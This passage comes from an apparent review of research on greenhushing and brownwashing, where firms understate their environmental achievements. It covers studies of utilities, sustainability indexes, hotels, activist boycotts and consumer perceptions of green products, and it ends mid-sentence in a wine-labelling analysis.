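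Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn read the earlier research as showing that investors reward environmental performance when it lowers the risk of lawsuits, fines or new regulation, and otherwise treat it as a cost. This would explain why the older findings differ. *Voluntary Abatement and Market Value*, a study of 635 companies that reported their toxic releases, found some evidence that firms that failed to improve lost market value, which fits this reading. American law did not limit most greenhouse gas emissions at the time of Climate Leaders, so companies did not avoid fines by cutting them voluntarily. If this is right, investors give managers a reason to hide carbon cuts mainly in places where carbon is unregulated and regulation seems unlikely.

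These studies are also hard to use as an explanation for understatement, because a company that joined Climate Leaders was promising to spend money, whereas a company that understates an achievement has already spent it. Investors may object to a promise because they hope to stop the spending or because they can't tell how much it will cost. A completed cut has a known cost, though it may suggest that more spending will follow. Jacobs and colleagues recommend that companies announce achievements rather than intentions. In *Shareholder Value Effects of Voluntary Emissions Reduction*, Jacobs (2014) later examined whether announcing a cut before or after making it could help explain the mixed results of research on emission cuts.

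Event studies may also underestimate the penalty, because they include only news that became public. If managers can guess how investors will react, those who expect a large fall in the share price will keep quiet, and researchers will mostly observe companies that expected a small fall or a gain. This problem is worst for companies' own announcements. It applies less to the gains after *Newsweek*'s rankings, because the magazine ranked firms whether or not they wanted the publicity.

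### Utilities that reported less than they cut

Event studies show at most that managers have a motive. To find out whether managers act on it, researchers need to compare what a company achieved with what it claimed. Kim and Lyon had an unusual chance to do this with American electric utilities, because each company in their sample supplied relevant figures to two federal agencies.

Utilities reported one set of figures to the Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program, a public registry that the Department of Energy ran from 1994. Its rules were loose, to encourage firms to join. A utility could report on the whole company or on individual projects, and it could measure its cuts against its past emissions or against an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. The other set was in Form 1, an annual return to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that includes the fuel a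 utility burned. A company officer and an independent accountant must certify this form, and the officer and the company can face significant penalties if it is false.

Kim and Lyon calculated emissions from the fuel that utilities burned. Coal contains about 26 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion British thermal units (Btu), and natural gas about 14.5 million. Each tonne of carbon becomes roughly 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A utility that uses 10 trillion Btu a year emits about 960,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it burns coal and 535,000 if it burns gas, so switching from coal to gas cuts about 425,000 tonnes. Power companies had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so all the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air. Where fuel data were missing, Kim and Lyon used readings from smokestack monitors, adjusted downwards because the monitors tend to read too high.

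They then compared the cut that each utility reported, R, with the cut they had calculated, A:

X = (R − A)/R.

For a utility that reports a cut of 100,000 tonnes, the measure works as follows.

| Actual change in emissions | A (tonnes) | X | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 150,000 tonnes | 150,000 | −0.5 | The utility understated its cut |
| Fell by 50,000 tonnes | 50,000 | 0.5 | The utility overstated its cut |
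| Rose by 20,000 tonnes | −20,000 | 1.2 | The utility claimed a cut when its emissions had risen |

Kim and Lyon divided by the reported cut because the actual cut is negative whenever emissions rise. As a result, overstating and understating a cut by the same factor give scores of different sizes. A utility that reports double its real cut scores 0.5, while one that reports half scores −1. The score can be far below zero when the reported cut is very small. If the utility in the first row had reported only 10,000 tonnes, X would be −14.

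The sample covers 54 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 observations, each for one utility in one year. The average of X is 2.5 per cent and the median is 5.5 per cent. Many observations are close to zero, which means those reports were roughly accurate. The rest vary widely in both directions, and the standard deviation is 54 percentage points. Because the median is positive, utilities understated their cuts in fewer than half of the observations.

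The registry may have been less reliable as a whole than the average of 2.5 per cent suggests. In an earlier study (2011), Kim and Lyon found that its members together reported cuts while their combined emissions rose. Both results could hold if a few large utilities exaggerated heavily, because the average of X gives large and small companies equal weight.

### Growth, deregulation and profits

Kim and Lyon expected that whether a utility overstated or understated its emissions cuts would depend on which audience mattered most to it at the time. They compared each utility with itself from year to year, so that permanent differences between companies could not produce the results. Growing utilities, which need permits for new plants, tended to overstate their cuts. This fits their expectation, because regulators treat a company more favourably if it has taken voluntary action on the environment.

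Deregulation had the opposite effect. Regulators had traditionally set the return a utility could earn on its capital, which partly protected shareholders from the consequences of its spending. When states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, shareholders lost that protection and had more reason to worry about costs. Of the 54 utilities, 22 operated in at least one state that deregulated. In Kim and Lyon's basic analysis, model 1, full deregulation lowered X by 13.4 percentage points, so a utility that had been reporting its cuts accurately would then report about 88 tonnes for every 100 it cut. The estimate is negative in all 13 of their models.

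Profits also affected X, but in opposite directions in the two kinds of market. In model 6, a $1 billion fall in annual net income lowered X by 15.7 points in a deregulated state, as Kim and Lyon's theory predicts. In a regulated state, the same fall raised X by 11 points. The theory does not explain why less profitable utilities exaggerated more there.

A $1 billion fall in net income is far larger than most of these companies would experience, since their average net income was $166 million. A more realistic fall of one standard deviation, or $288 million, would lower X in a deregulated state by 4.5 points, which is small compared with X's standard deviation of 54 points.

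Scrutiny weakened both tendencies. Kim and Lyon measured scrutiny in each state by the environmental voting records of its members of Congress, the number of enforcement actions against polluters, and membership in the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. They quote effect sizes for Sierra Club membership, comparing a state with no members to one with the average of 1.7 per thousand people. The table shows what their estimates imply for a change of one standard deviation.

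| Model | Change in the utility | X with no Sierra Club members | X with average membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Output grows by 17% | Rises by 10.7 points | Rises by 3.8 points |
| 12 | Net income falls by $288 million in a deregulated state | Falls by 51 points | Falls by 35 points |

Kim and Lyon overstate the effect of growth a hundredfold. They write that growth of 1 per cent leads to 63.2 per cent more greenwashing where there are no Sierra Club members, and 22.6 per cent more where membership is average. In their summary statistics, growth has a mean of 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.170. These must be fractions, meaning 0.7 per cent and 17 per cent, because a utility's output varies by far more than 0.17 per cent from year to year. The 63.2 points therefore apply to a doubling of output, and growth of 1 per cent adds about 0.6 points.

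The estimates for profits in model 12 are much less reliable. Kim and Lyon report that a $1 billion fall in profits goes with 188.1 per cent more brownwashing when there are no Sierra Club members and 133.4 per cent more at average membership. These figures omit a smaller opposing effect that Kim and Lyon included in model 6. Including it lowers the figures to 177.2 and 122.5 per cent, which the table uses. Even then, the effect at average membership is about eight times as large as in model 6.

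Model 12 estimates the combined effect of profits, deregulation and membership, but does not allow membership to change the effect of profits or deregulation separately. Some of its measures also rise and fall almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The key estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, because chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. The study is therefore some evidence that scrutiny discourages understatement when profits are low, but little evidence of how much. Findings from other settings suggest the opposite.

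Kim and Lyon also replaced a utility's profits with ten different measures of its profits relative to its peers. Low profits under deregulation still went with understatement, which fits the theory, because shareholders can move their money to a more profitable company. They expected growth relative to peers to have no significant effect, since a utility needs permits however fast its rivals are growing, and it mostly had none. This result is less informative, because they tested it in model 5, where ordinary growth has no significant effect either.

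### Whether the gap was deliberate

Kim and Lyon observed the gap between two sets of figures and inferred the motive. A utility could produce the same gap without hiding anything. Suppose it upgraded one plant, cut emissions there by 100,000 tonnes and reported that project accurately, as the registry allowed. If another plant was closed for repairs for part of the year and the company's total emissions fell by 150,000 tonnes, X would be −0.5.

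Kim and Lyon tested whether it mattered if a utility reported on projects or on the whole company. They found no significant effect, and their other results did not change. Each company also used the same type of reporting throughout, so comparing a company with itself over time removes any constant effect of that choice. This is a good answer to the claim that project reporting explains everything, but it does not account for changes in which projects a company reported, or for events outside those projects that altered its total emissions in a particular year.

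Deregulation could cause such events. A utility that sold a coal plant after its market opened would burn less fuel, so its calculated emissions would fall, even if it sensibly didn't claim the sale as an environmental achievement. Growth could have the opposite effect, because a company that generates more electricity usually emits more, while the savings from its reported projects may not change. Kim and Lyon allowed for changes in each utility's output and emissions, which should remove part of this problem. But they measured those changes as percentages of the company's total, whereas X depends on tonnes relative to the cut the company reported, so some of the effect could remain.

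The link with low profits also has a simpler possible explanation. Identifying projects, calculating the emissions savings and completing the forms all take staff time. A utility under pressure to reduce costs might assign fewer people to a voluntary registry and fail to report some of its emissions cuts. Shareholder pressure would still have led it to understate its performance, but the motive would be to save money on paperwork rather than to hide environmental spending.

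It is also puzzling that companies would understate their cuts in the registry to satisfy shareholders. The Department of Energy told companies that the registry would bring them publicity and better relations with regulators, and they could hope for credit for their early cuts if the government later limited emissions. Understating a cut put that credit at risk. It would help a company whose shareholders read the registry and objected to large cuts, but Kim and Lyon do not show that shareholders read it. Shareholders might have learned of a large reported cut through the press or the company's own publicity, but the study did not examine either.

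Kim and Lyon may have developed their explanation after seeing the data, which is another reason for caution. Their paper presents its hypotheses before its results, as papers usually do, but in *Brownwashing*, the University of Michigan's press release on the study, Lyon recalled that after first seeing the data "it took us a while to figure out a sensible explanation". If they developed the theory to explain a pattern they had already noticed, that pattern supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would. The theory needs to be tested on other data.

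The utilities data that Kim and Lyon analysed end in 2003, and most of the event studies' evidence on Climate Leaders comes from later years, so the event studies provide only limited independent support. Companies that joined Climate Leaders between 2002 and 2005 had an average return of −0.73 per cent, which, with only 22 companies, was not statistically different from zero. The significant average loss came later, among companies that joined between 2006 and 2008. Managers may still have feared their shareholders' reaction in the 1990s, but this evidence can't show that their fear was justified.

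The method also excludes utilities that reported nothing. For them, R is zero and X has no value, so the study measures brownwashing but not greenhushing. Kim and Lyon argue that this probably makes understatement look rarer than it was. In their 2011 study, utilities outside the registry were more likely to be shrinking, which on their theory should make them more inclined to understate. That is plausible, but a shrinking utility also had less need of the goodwill the registry offered, and may have stayed out without wanting to hide its cuts. The same study found that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join, so a utility could have stayed out for reasons unrelated to its shareholders.

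Kim and Lyon expect their findings to apply beyond electricity, because chemical, steel, paper and oil companies also need permits to expand and face impatient shareholders when profits fall. The argument about permits applies easily to those industries. But their strongest evidence about shareholders comes from deregulation, and few other industries have moved so abruptly from returns set by regulators to open competition. Kim and Lyon call for research in other settings, though a convincing replication would need both voluntary claims and certified records of what each company did, which are rarely available together.

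## Activists' demands and accusations of hypocrisy

Shareholders may object that an emissions cut cost too much, while campaigners are more likely to object that it was too small or that the firm is also polluting a river. Either of these criticisms from campaigners can persuade a manager to keep quiet about the cut. The manager may fear that announcing a cut of 10,000 tonnes will lead campaigners to demand 20,000, or that they will respond to a true claim about emissions by pointing to the polluted river and accusing the firm of hypocrisy.

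The two fears would keep different firms silent. Even a firm with a spotless record could face further demands, but critics can accuse a firm of hypocrisy only if they can point to something it has done. Cleaning up the river would answer that charge, but campaigners could then use the achievement as a basis for new demands.

### Success and further demands

Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a year of high output, so managers held output down. Suppose news of an emissions cut earns a manufacturer goodwill worth $1 million, and campaigners respond with demands that cost it $300,000 a year. Publicity pays if the demands last three years and loses money if they last four. If outsiders can't measure its emissions themselves, the manufacturer can make the cut and conceal it, an option the Soviet manager often lacked.

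Huang, Francoeur and Brammer (2022) ran the largest test of this idea in *What drives and curbs brownwashing?* They used 5,459 firm-year observations from 2007 to 2017, an average of about 500 firms a year. They conclude that industry leaders brownwash to avoid peer pressure and excessive attention from stakeholders, and to preserve their lead.

Attention from stakeholders is another example of the ratchet effect. Peer pressure could come from rivals who resent a firm for raising the standard for everyone else. The wish to preserve a lead is harder to interpret, because a firm gains no reputation from a lead that nobody knows about. It makes more sense as a concern about proprietary costs, if the leader wants to keep rivals from learning how far behind they are and catching up.

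Huang and colleagues add that firms that want to be seen as legitimate therefore converge on an informal industry standard of disclosure. This suggests a less strategic explanation for understatement. If three firms deserve environmental scores of 80, 50 and 20, but all publish the kind of report that would suit a firm at 50, the leader understates its performance by 30 points and the laggard overstates its performance by 30. This could happen without any firm acting out of fear, for example because all three copied the same template or hired the same consultants.

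Measurement error can create the same pattern. Researchers can't audit every firm in a large study, so they usually compare a database's score for a firm's performance with a score for its disclosure. Suppose two firms both deserve a 60 for performance, and their disclosures also score 60. If the database mistakenly scores one firm's performance at 70 and the other's at 50, the first will look like a leader that brownwashes and the second like a weaker firm that greenwashes. The more errors the performance scores contain, the more leaders will seem to understate their performance.

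Sound environmental governance curbs brownwashing, according to Huang and colleagues. A board committee and a fixed reporting procedure may leave managers less freedom to omit an awkward achievement from the annual report. A general preference for openness could also explain the result, since a firm that discloses its committees is likely to disclose its emissions too. The result fits badly with the scrutiny model of Li, Moreau and Chan, in which the firms with the most environmental initiatives cut back their publicity.

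### The banks that did not follow HSBC

Banking may be an example of the ratchet. In 2005, HSBC became the first major bank to declare itself carbon neutral, and its competitors were slow to follow. They may have feared raising expectations that they would then have to meet. A bank that offsets the emissions from its own offices invites questions about the much larger emissions of the oil and coal companies it lends to.

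There is little evidence for this explanation. *UBS and Climate Change*, a Harvard Business School teaching case, describes a senior UBS director studying a chart that showed his bank behind its competitors' public commitments. His staff had given him options ranging from holding emissions at their current level to full carbon neutrality. In 2006 UBS chose a target between the two and announced that it would cut emissions by 40 per cent from their 2004 level by 2012. A bank that feared any public commitment would not have announced this target, but UBS may still have wanted to avoid the most demanding option.

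More importantly, a bank that declines to become carbon neutral is openly doing less, rather than understating what it does. The ratchet can therefore reduce environmental action itself, as it reduced output in Soviet factories.

HSBC's later history gives some support to the banks that held back. In July 2025 it left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that had pledged to align their lending with net-zero emissions. Hinks (2025) reported in *Customers leave HSBC after sustainability ‘misstep’* that some client companies said they would end their association with HSBC as a result. The investor briefing *Director Voting Research Note HSBC* (2026) then criticised the bank for significantly weakening its oil and gas policy. HSBC had previously refused direct finance for new fields approved after 31 December 2021, and the briefing warned that the policy's new wording might allow the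 bank to finance some of them.

Nobody can accuse a bank of weakening a policy it never had. But the briefing also compared HSBC with other banks and placed it well behind Barclays, BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole, and a bank that had never adopted a policy would fare even worse in that comparison. A manager could conclude from the episode that it is dangerous to make commitments early, or only that it is dangerous to abandon them.

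### Whether activists choose firms with good reputations

If managers are right to fear attention, activists should target well-regarded firms more often than others. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) tested this with corporate boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005. It compared the prediction that a good reputation acts as a halo, leading activists to leave a firm alone or forgive an occasional lapse, with the prediction that it is a liability that attracts them.

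The results fit the liability prediction better. Firms were more likely to face a boycott if they had a better reputation beforehand, or if they had made more announcements about social responsibility in the previous six months. Silence would remove only part of the risk, because a firm can stop issuing announcements but can't easily shed its reputation.

Gilad (2013), reviewing the study for the legal journal Jotwell, found the result for reputation unsurprising. Reputation in this sense mostly reflects profits and commercial success, and campaigns get more attention by attacking a well-known company. She thought the result for announcements was more troubling, unless announcements are a poor guide to how firms behave and activists recognize this. In that case, activists were targeting firms that made impressive claims, which is a reason for firms to avoid empty claims but not to hide real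 achievements.

Campaigners often write to a company for months before they call a boycott. A company that expects a boycott may prepare by issuing more announcements about its good works, which would then precede the boycott without having caused it.

King and McDonnell suggest two reasons for what they found. A famous target brings activists publicity for their cause. And a firm known for responsibility has created expectations, so conduct that falls short is more noticeable and does more damage. Only the second reason concerns the gap between a firm's claims and its conduct. The boycott study shows that firms with good reputations attract activists, but neither this finding nor the two reasons for it show a ratchet, in which activists ask for more on an issue because the firm has met their last demands on it.

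Newspapers seem to treat well-regarded firms in a similar way. Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee examined press reports of several thousand oil and chemical spills between 2001 and 2007, in a 2012 paper subtitled *CSR Strategy and Newspaper Coverage of Negative Firm Events*. Companies with the best and the worst environmental records got the most coverage, while spills by those in the middle were more likely to go relatively unnoticed. They advise companies that want to avoid such attention to stay away from both ends of the rankings. For a company already near the top, the easiest way to follow this advice is to look more average than it is.

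Research on larger accidents reached a partly different conclusion about companies with the worst records. Polidoro, Chandler and Yang studied 113 major oil spills by 23 companies in the United States between 1985 and 2016. They found that the media were less likely to cover repeat offenders responsible for larger spills, as the Academy of Management reported in *Why You're Unlikely to Hear About a Company's Bad Behavior* (2020). Polidoro's explanation is that journalists look for novelty, and a spill by a company that everyone already distrusts isn't new. The studies conflict over whether a bad record increases or reduces coverage, but neither gives a company with a good record much reason to expect that reporters will overlook its accidents.

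### How an accusation of hypocrisy works

General Electric (GE) faced this problem in 2005, when it launched Ecomagination, a campaign to sell and promote cleaner technology such as wind turbines and more efficient locomotives. Two GE factories had discharged toxic chemicals called PCBs into New York's Hudson River until 1977, and the company had campaigned against a government plan to dredge them up. Critics could accept every figure in the Ecomagination advertisements and still ask why a company that promoted its concern for the environment had resisted cleaning up the Hudson.

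Conduct other than pollution can also contradict a firm's environmental claims. In 2009 Verizon Wireless, an American mobile phone company, sponsored a rally in West Virginia organised by the coal company Massey Energy, and environmental campaigners urged Verizon's customers to protest. Any phone company could expect criticism for that sponsorship, but if it also advertised its energy savings, critics could quote the advertisements as evidence of hypocrisy.

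In an example from outside environmental policy, McDonald's turned its golden arches upside down to form a W for International Women's Day. According to Carlos and Lewis's LSE post, critics immediately called this hypocritical because the company had a history of underpaying workers, many of them mothers, and had lobbied against minimum wage increases. McDonald's would have avoided that day's criticism if it had left its sign alone, even though its pay would have been no better.

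In each case the company's statement could have been true and still hurt the company. An accusation of greenwashing, in the strict sense, is that the claim itself misleads, so a company can answer it with evidence that the claim is accurate. That evidence doesn't answer an accusation of hypocrisy, because critics who make it start from the claim rather than dispute it.

GE nevertheless kept promoting Ecomagination for years. It was selling turbines and locomotives, so green publicity could bring in orders. A company that has won a place in a sustainability index has fewer sales to gain from publicizing it, and may be more willing to keep quiet.

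### Silence about the Dow Jones Sustainability Index

In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis used one such index, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index (DJSI), which began in 1999 and admits companies that score near the top of their industry in an annual assessment. The DJSI suits a study of greenhushing because its provider chooses the members and publishes the list, so researchers know that a company belongs whether or not the company mentions it. Kim and Lyon could not detect this kind of silence with their utilities data.

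For each member, Carlos and Lewis searched sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for any evidence that the company had promoted its membership. A company that mentioned the index even once in a long report did not count as silent, so the study can't detect a company that moved the news from the front page to an appendix.

The share of members that publicised their membership rose from 15 per cent in 1999 to 78 per cent in 2014, which Carlos and Lewis attribute to growing recognition of the index. The 85 per cent that said nothing in 1999 were not necessarily concealing their membership. The index had just been created, and they probably did not mention it because few readers would have known what it was.

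The useful comparison is therefore between companies under threat and other members. Carlos and Lewis looked for events that damaged a company's environmental reputation, such as an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or an activist campaign over environmental misdeeds. Companies that had recently suffered such an event were less likely to publicise their membership. The semiconductor company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years. It reported this in its annual sustainability report except for two years when it was fighting a lawsuit over a plan to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

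AMD's silence is better evidence of intent than IKEA's because it began and ended with the lawsuit. A company that lacked the staff to write about the index, or did not think it worth mentioning, would be unlikely to stop and resume at those times.

### Why the subject of the threat matters

Carlos and Lewis found that companies kept quiet about the certificate when the threat appeared to directly contradict what it implied. Bad publicity in general did not have this effect. The effect was stronger when a company had a strong reputation in the same field as the certificate, and when its audience understood and valued the certificate.

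A simple calculation shows how these findings can be consistent. Suppose a company gains 2 units of goodwill by publicising its membership and would lose 20 if accused of hypocrisy. Publicity is worthwhile if the chance of an accusation is below 2/20, or 10 per cent.

In an ordinary year the chance of an accusation might be 2 per cent, so the company publishes. After an oil spill the chance might rise to 15 per cent, so the company stays silent. A price-fixing scandal would also hurt the company, but critics would find it awkward to contrast price-fixing with an environmental index. The chance of an accusation would therefore stay near 2 per cent, and the company may be especially glad to have good news to report.

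A strong environmental reputation makes an accusation more damaging, because the company has more to lose and the contrast between its reputation and the accusation makes a better story. If the damage doubles to 40, the cut-off falls to 5 per cent, so a minor lawsuit that an average company could ignore is enough to keep this one silent.

When the public understands a certificate better, a company can become either more or less likely to publicise it. Better understanding might raise the value of publicity from 2 to 3, which lifts the cut-off to 15 per cent and makes the company keener to speak in an ordinary year. But it also helps critics, who can't explain the contradiction to an audience that doesn't know what the certificate stands for. If it raises the chance of an accusation after a spill from 15 to 30 per cent, the company is further from publishing than before. This is how publicity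 could become much more common overall between 1999 and 2014 while scandals became a stronger deterrent.

However, the index covers social and economic matters as well as environmental ones, so a labour dispute contradicts part of the assessment. The study's logic depends more on how audiences see the index, and how managers think audiences see it, than on what its assessors measure.

Caution about litigation could also explain some of the silence. During an environmental lawsuit, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible about the environment, in case the other side uses its statements in court. The company would then go quiet on the same subject as the threat, and AMD's case fits this explanation as well as it fits hypocrisy avoidance. But legal caution explains less well why companies go quiet after an activist campaign that never reaches court, and it gives no obvious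 reason why a better-known certificate should make them more cautious.

The study also does not show that the silent companies were right to worry. The accusation they feared did not happen, but that may be because they kept quiet or because nobody would have cared about a line in a sustainability report. GE, Verizon and McDonald's all drew critics with national campaigns or a public event, which are much more provocative than mentioning an index in a report read mainly by specialists.

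### Firms that respond by saying more

Other research seems to point the other way. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies made more claims about their good works afterwards. They describe such claims as a way to dilute activists' accusations without refuting them. The company avoids the subject of the complaint and gives the public other reasons to think well of it.

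That last detail largely reconciles the two studies. A clothing company under attack for conditions in its factories can announce a donation to schools without prompting the public to compare the announcement with those conditions. If it announced a prize for its treatment of workers, critics would immediately make that comparison. So a firm under attack may talk more about its good conduct in general but less about its conduct on the issue in dispute, and someone who only counted its press releases would miss the second change.

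Subject matter may also explain why Kim and Lyon found that scrutiny discouraged understatement among utilities with falling profits. General monitoring makes any inaccurate figure riskier, including one that is too low. Carlos and Lewis studied companies already caught up in a specific controversy, for which even an accurate statement was risky. Pressure from environmentalists can therefore encourage accurate disclosure when they monitor companies generally, but silence when they accuse a company of something specific. Carlos and Lewis warn that efforts to hold companies to account may stifle the practices activists want to encourage.

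### Silence among hotels

Carlos and Lewis studied only companies that had been admitted to an index of sustainability leaders. Khan, Nieto-García and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, compared the online content of 300 British hotels with their sustainability ratings. They found that greenhushing was widespread, especially among the less sustainable hotels.

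The researchers looked at hotels' websites, Booking.com profiles and social media accounts. *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, by Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan, reports that 62 per cent of the websites had no information about sustainability and only 2 per cent of the social media posts mentioned it. The study covered over 56,000 Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the doctoral thesis that includes it, *How and Why Organisations (Under)Communicate the Sustainability of their Practices*. That is an average of nearly 190 posts per hotel, of which fewer than four were about sustainability.

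It is hard to know how many posts would be normal. Hotels use social media mostly to sell rooms, meals and weddings, and a hotel that mentions its solar panels in 2 per cent of its posts might not be hiding them. The figure for websites is stronger evidence, because a page about sustainability costs little and does not displace other content.

To find out why hotels were so quiet, the researchers interviewed 16 marketers from several service industries, including accommodation, food and wellness. The marketers said they feared accusations of greenwashing. They also lacked confidence that their sustainability practices were effective, and many relied on certificates from outside organisations to communicate those practices.

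Fear of a greenwashing accusation can differ from the similar motive that Carlos and Lewis describe. AMD had no reason to doubt that it belonged to the index, but a hotel manager may be unsure whether new light bulbs have saved any energy. If the savings are trivial, a manager who doesn't mention them isn't understating the hotel's environmental performance.

Reliance on certificates also makes it harder to call a hotel silent. A hotel with a sustainability badge on its Booking.com profile was telling customers something, even if its own website did not mention sustainability. Nieto-Garcia and colleagues warn that a badge gives little information about what a hotel has done, and that a business can suffer when a scheme loses credibility. The risk is real. Booking.com withdrew its own scheme, Travel Sustainable, in 2024 after the Dutch consumer authority objected that it could mislead travellers.

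### Leaders or laggards

Huang and colleagues conclude that industry leaders understate their performance, whereas Khan and colleagues find that greenhushing is most common among less sustainable hotels. Both could be right about the same industry, because the findings depend heavily on what researchers count.

In the Peak District study by Font and colleagues, 31 tourism businesses mentioned on their websites 30 per cent of the actions recorded in their sustainability audits. Suppose each practice at every business had a 30 per cent chance of appearing on the website, independently of the others. No business would then be more secretive than any other, but the usual measures would still rank some as more secretive.

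| Practices carried out | Average number mentioned | Average number unmentioned | Chance that the website mentions none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3% |

If researchers count the practices that hotels leave unmentioned, the most sustainable hotels seem to greenhush most, because they leave out seven. If researchers instead look for websites with nothing about sustainability, the least sustainable hotels seem to greenhush most, since about half of them are silent. Of these measures, only the share of practices communicated correctly shows no difference between the hotels. Calculating it requires an audit of what each business does, which is practical for 31 small businesses but very expensive for 500 large companies.

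Some of the less sustainable hotels may also have had blank websites because they had no practices to mention, a possibility the table leaves out. That would not be greenhushing, which requires a real achievement. The more such hotels a sample includes, the more common greenhushing will seem among less sustainable hotels.

Company size may also explain some of the disagreement. A large listed company usually has staff to write its sustainability report, and investors and rating agencies that ask for one. It will rarely say nothing, so if it understates its performance, it does so by leaving things out or keeping to the industry's usual format. A small hotel has no such routine and can easily end up saying nothing. Comparing leaders among large companies with laggards among hotels therefore mixes the effects of performance and resources. Comparing large and small hotels that have taken the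 same number of actions would separate the two.

The motives should also be strongest in different kinds of firms. Fear of further demands should be greatest among firms with the best records, because they have most to reveal and campaigners can hold up their results as the new standard. Doubt about whether a practice works should be greatest among firms that have done little. Hypocrisy avoidance should be most common among firms with mixed records, which have achievements to claim but also failings that critics can use to contradict them. Carlos and Lewis found it in such companies, which were in the index but also in trouble.

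Of the three explanations, hypocrisy avoidance currently has the strongest evidence. The DJSI study identified an achievement that outsiders could verify, followed companies over time and tested a prediction about when they would fall silent. The hotel study reports managers' own accounts of their doubts, but it covers only 16 managers, who were explaining their industry's silence when greenwashing was much in the news. The evidence for the fear of further demands consists of a large statistical study, whose pattern could arise from imitation or measurement error, and a story about banks that may simply have chosen to do less.

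## Customers who expect a worse product

Customers can give a firm a reason to keep quiet about its environmental improvements even if they approve of them. A shopper who reads that a detergent is less harmful to rivers may conclude that it is also worse at removing stains. She assumes that the maker had a limited budget, spent some of it on the environment, and either cut back on cleaning power or raised the price.

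This inference can put off people who care about the environment. A shopper might be willing to pay 50 cents more for a detergent that pollutes less. If a green label also makes her think there is a one in four chance that her shirts will stay dirty, and she would pay $3 to avoid that, the label lowers what she will pay by 25 cents.

Shoppers may have learned from experience to suspect that green products work less well. Falchi and colleagues trace this suspicion to a first generation of green products that did perform worse, and quote a complaint about green cleaners: "It costs twice as much to remove half the grime".

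A green label can also make a product look better, because people who learn one good thing about a product tend to assume others. In *The Sustainability Liability*, Luchs, Naylor and colleagues (2010) proposed that whether the label helps or hurts depends on what buyers want from the product. They argued that people associate ethical conduct with gentleness and selfish conduct with strength. A green label should therefore help sell baby shampoo, but may hurt a product that has to be powerful.

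### Shampoo, detergent and tyres

Luchs and colleagues first tested whether people associate ethical companies more with gentle products than with strong ones. They had 39 students sort words as fast as they could. The students took about 1.05 seconds per word when "ethical company" shared a key with "gentle product", and 1.47 seconds when it shared a key with "strong product".

The next two experiments tested preferences. In the first, 143 students compared two brands of baby shampoo and two of car shampoo. The brands in each pair differed only in their rating from a fictitious ethics council, which gave one brand 10 ("superb") and the other 5 ("average"). In the second, 68 students inspected two grey T-shirts, each lying in front of the detergent it had supposedly been washed in. One detergent was Seventh Generation, a green brand, and the other was Purex, which made no environmental claims.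 The researchers had washed both shirts in the same third detergent.

In both experiments, some students gave their own preference and others guessed the average consumer's. The researchers expected the guesses to be more candid, since nobody looks selfish by describing what other people buy. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger preference for the greener brand.

| Product | Score that means no preference | Students' own preference | Their guess about the average consumer |
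|---|---|---|---|
| Baby shampoo | 5 | 7.73 | 7.20 |
| Car shampoo | 5 | 7.49 | 6.13 |
| Laundry detergent | 4 | 4.36 | 2.59 |

People preferred the greener car shampoo to the less green one, though less strongly than they preferred the greener baby shampoo. The less green brand was favoured only for detergent, and only by students who were guessing about other people. Those who answered for themselves had no clear preference. *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, had given Seventh Generation, the greener detergent, 59 points out of 100 and Purex 47, so anyone who expected the greener one to clean less well was probably wrong.

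Luchs and colleagues treat the students' guesses about other people as closer to people's true preferences. The students may instead underestimate how much other people like green products, and the experiments don't establish which explanation is right. The difference may hardly matter for greenhushing, because a marketing manager also has to guess what other people want. A manager who guesses as the students did will leave environmental claims off the bottle even if customers would not have minded them.

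Firms can often deal with the suspicion without staying silent. In a fourth experiment, 311 students were given descriptions of car tyres, and some descriptions of a green tyre included a guarantee that it was strong. The researchers concluded that explicit information about strength makes sustainability less of a liability.

Newman, Gorlin and Dhar (2014) found another remedy, according to Falchi and colleagues. Customers are less likely to assume that quality has suffered when a firm describes the environmental benefit as unintentional. This suggests that customers imagine managers diverting money and effort from quality, since an accidental benefit takes neither. If they merely associated green products with gentleness, the firm's intentions wouldn't matter. But a firm that describes a deliberate improvement as an accident also misleads customers, if only modestly.

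The suspicion also seems to depend on which part of the product is green. Falchi and colleagues cite research by Skard and others that separates a product's core attributes from its peripheral ones. A shopper has less reason to worry about a detergent's recycled bottle than about its plant-based cleaning agent, because the agent is the part that removes dirt.

### Certified wine with and without a label

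The students in these experiments spent no money. Delmas and Grant (2008), in *Eco-Labeling Strategies*, looked for the same effect in California wine prices. Wine suits the question because many wineries with certified grapes did not mention the certification on the bottle, which is greenhushing towards shoppers. The certificates covered organic farming and biodynamic farming, a stricter form of organic farming that treats the farm as a self-sufficient ecosystem.

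The sample consisted of 13,426 wines from 1,495 wineries, with vintages from 1998 to 2005 and an average price of $35.48. Only 314 of the wines were certified, and about a third of those said so on the label. The certified wines averaged $40.54 without a label and $37.65 with one. These averages do not isolate the effect of the label, because the wines also differed in other ways, so Delmas and Grant estimated an equation of this form:

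ln(price) = β × certified + φ × label + other characteristics.

"Certified" equals 1 if a wine is made from certified grapes and 0 otherwise, and "label" equals 1 if the bottle says so. The other characteristics include the grape variety, region, vintage, winery and score in *Wine Spectator*, a magazine whose tasters do not know who made the wine. The estimate for β was 0.133, so certification was associated with a price about 13 per cent higher, while the estimate of −0.200 for φ meant that a label was associated with a price about 20 per cent lower.

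For a bottle that would cost $35 if its grapes were not certified, the percentages work out as follows.

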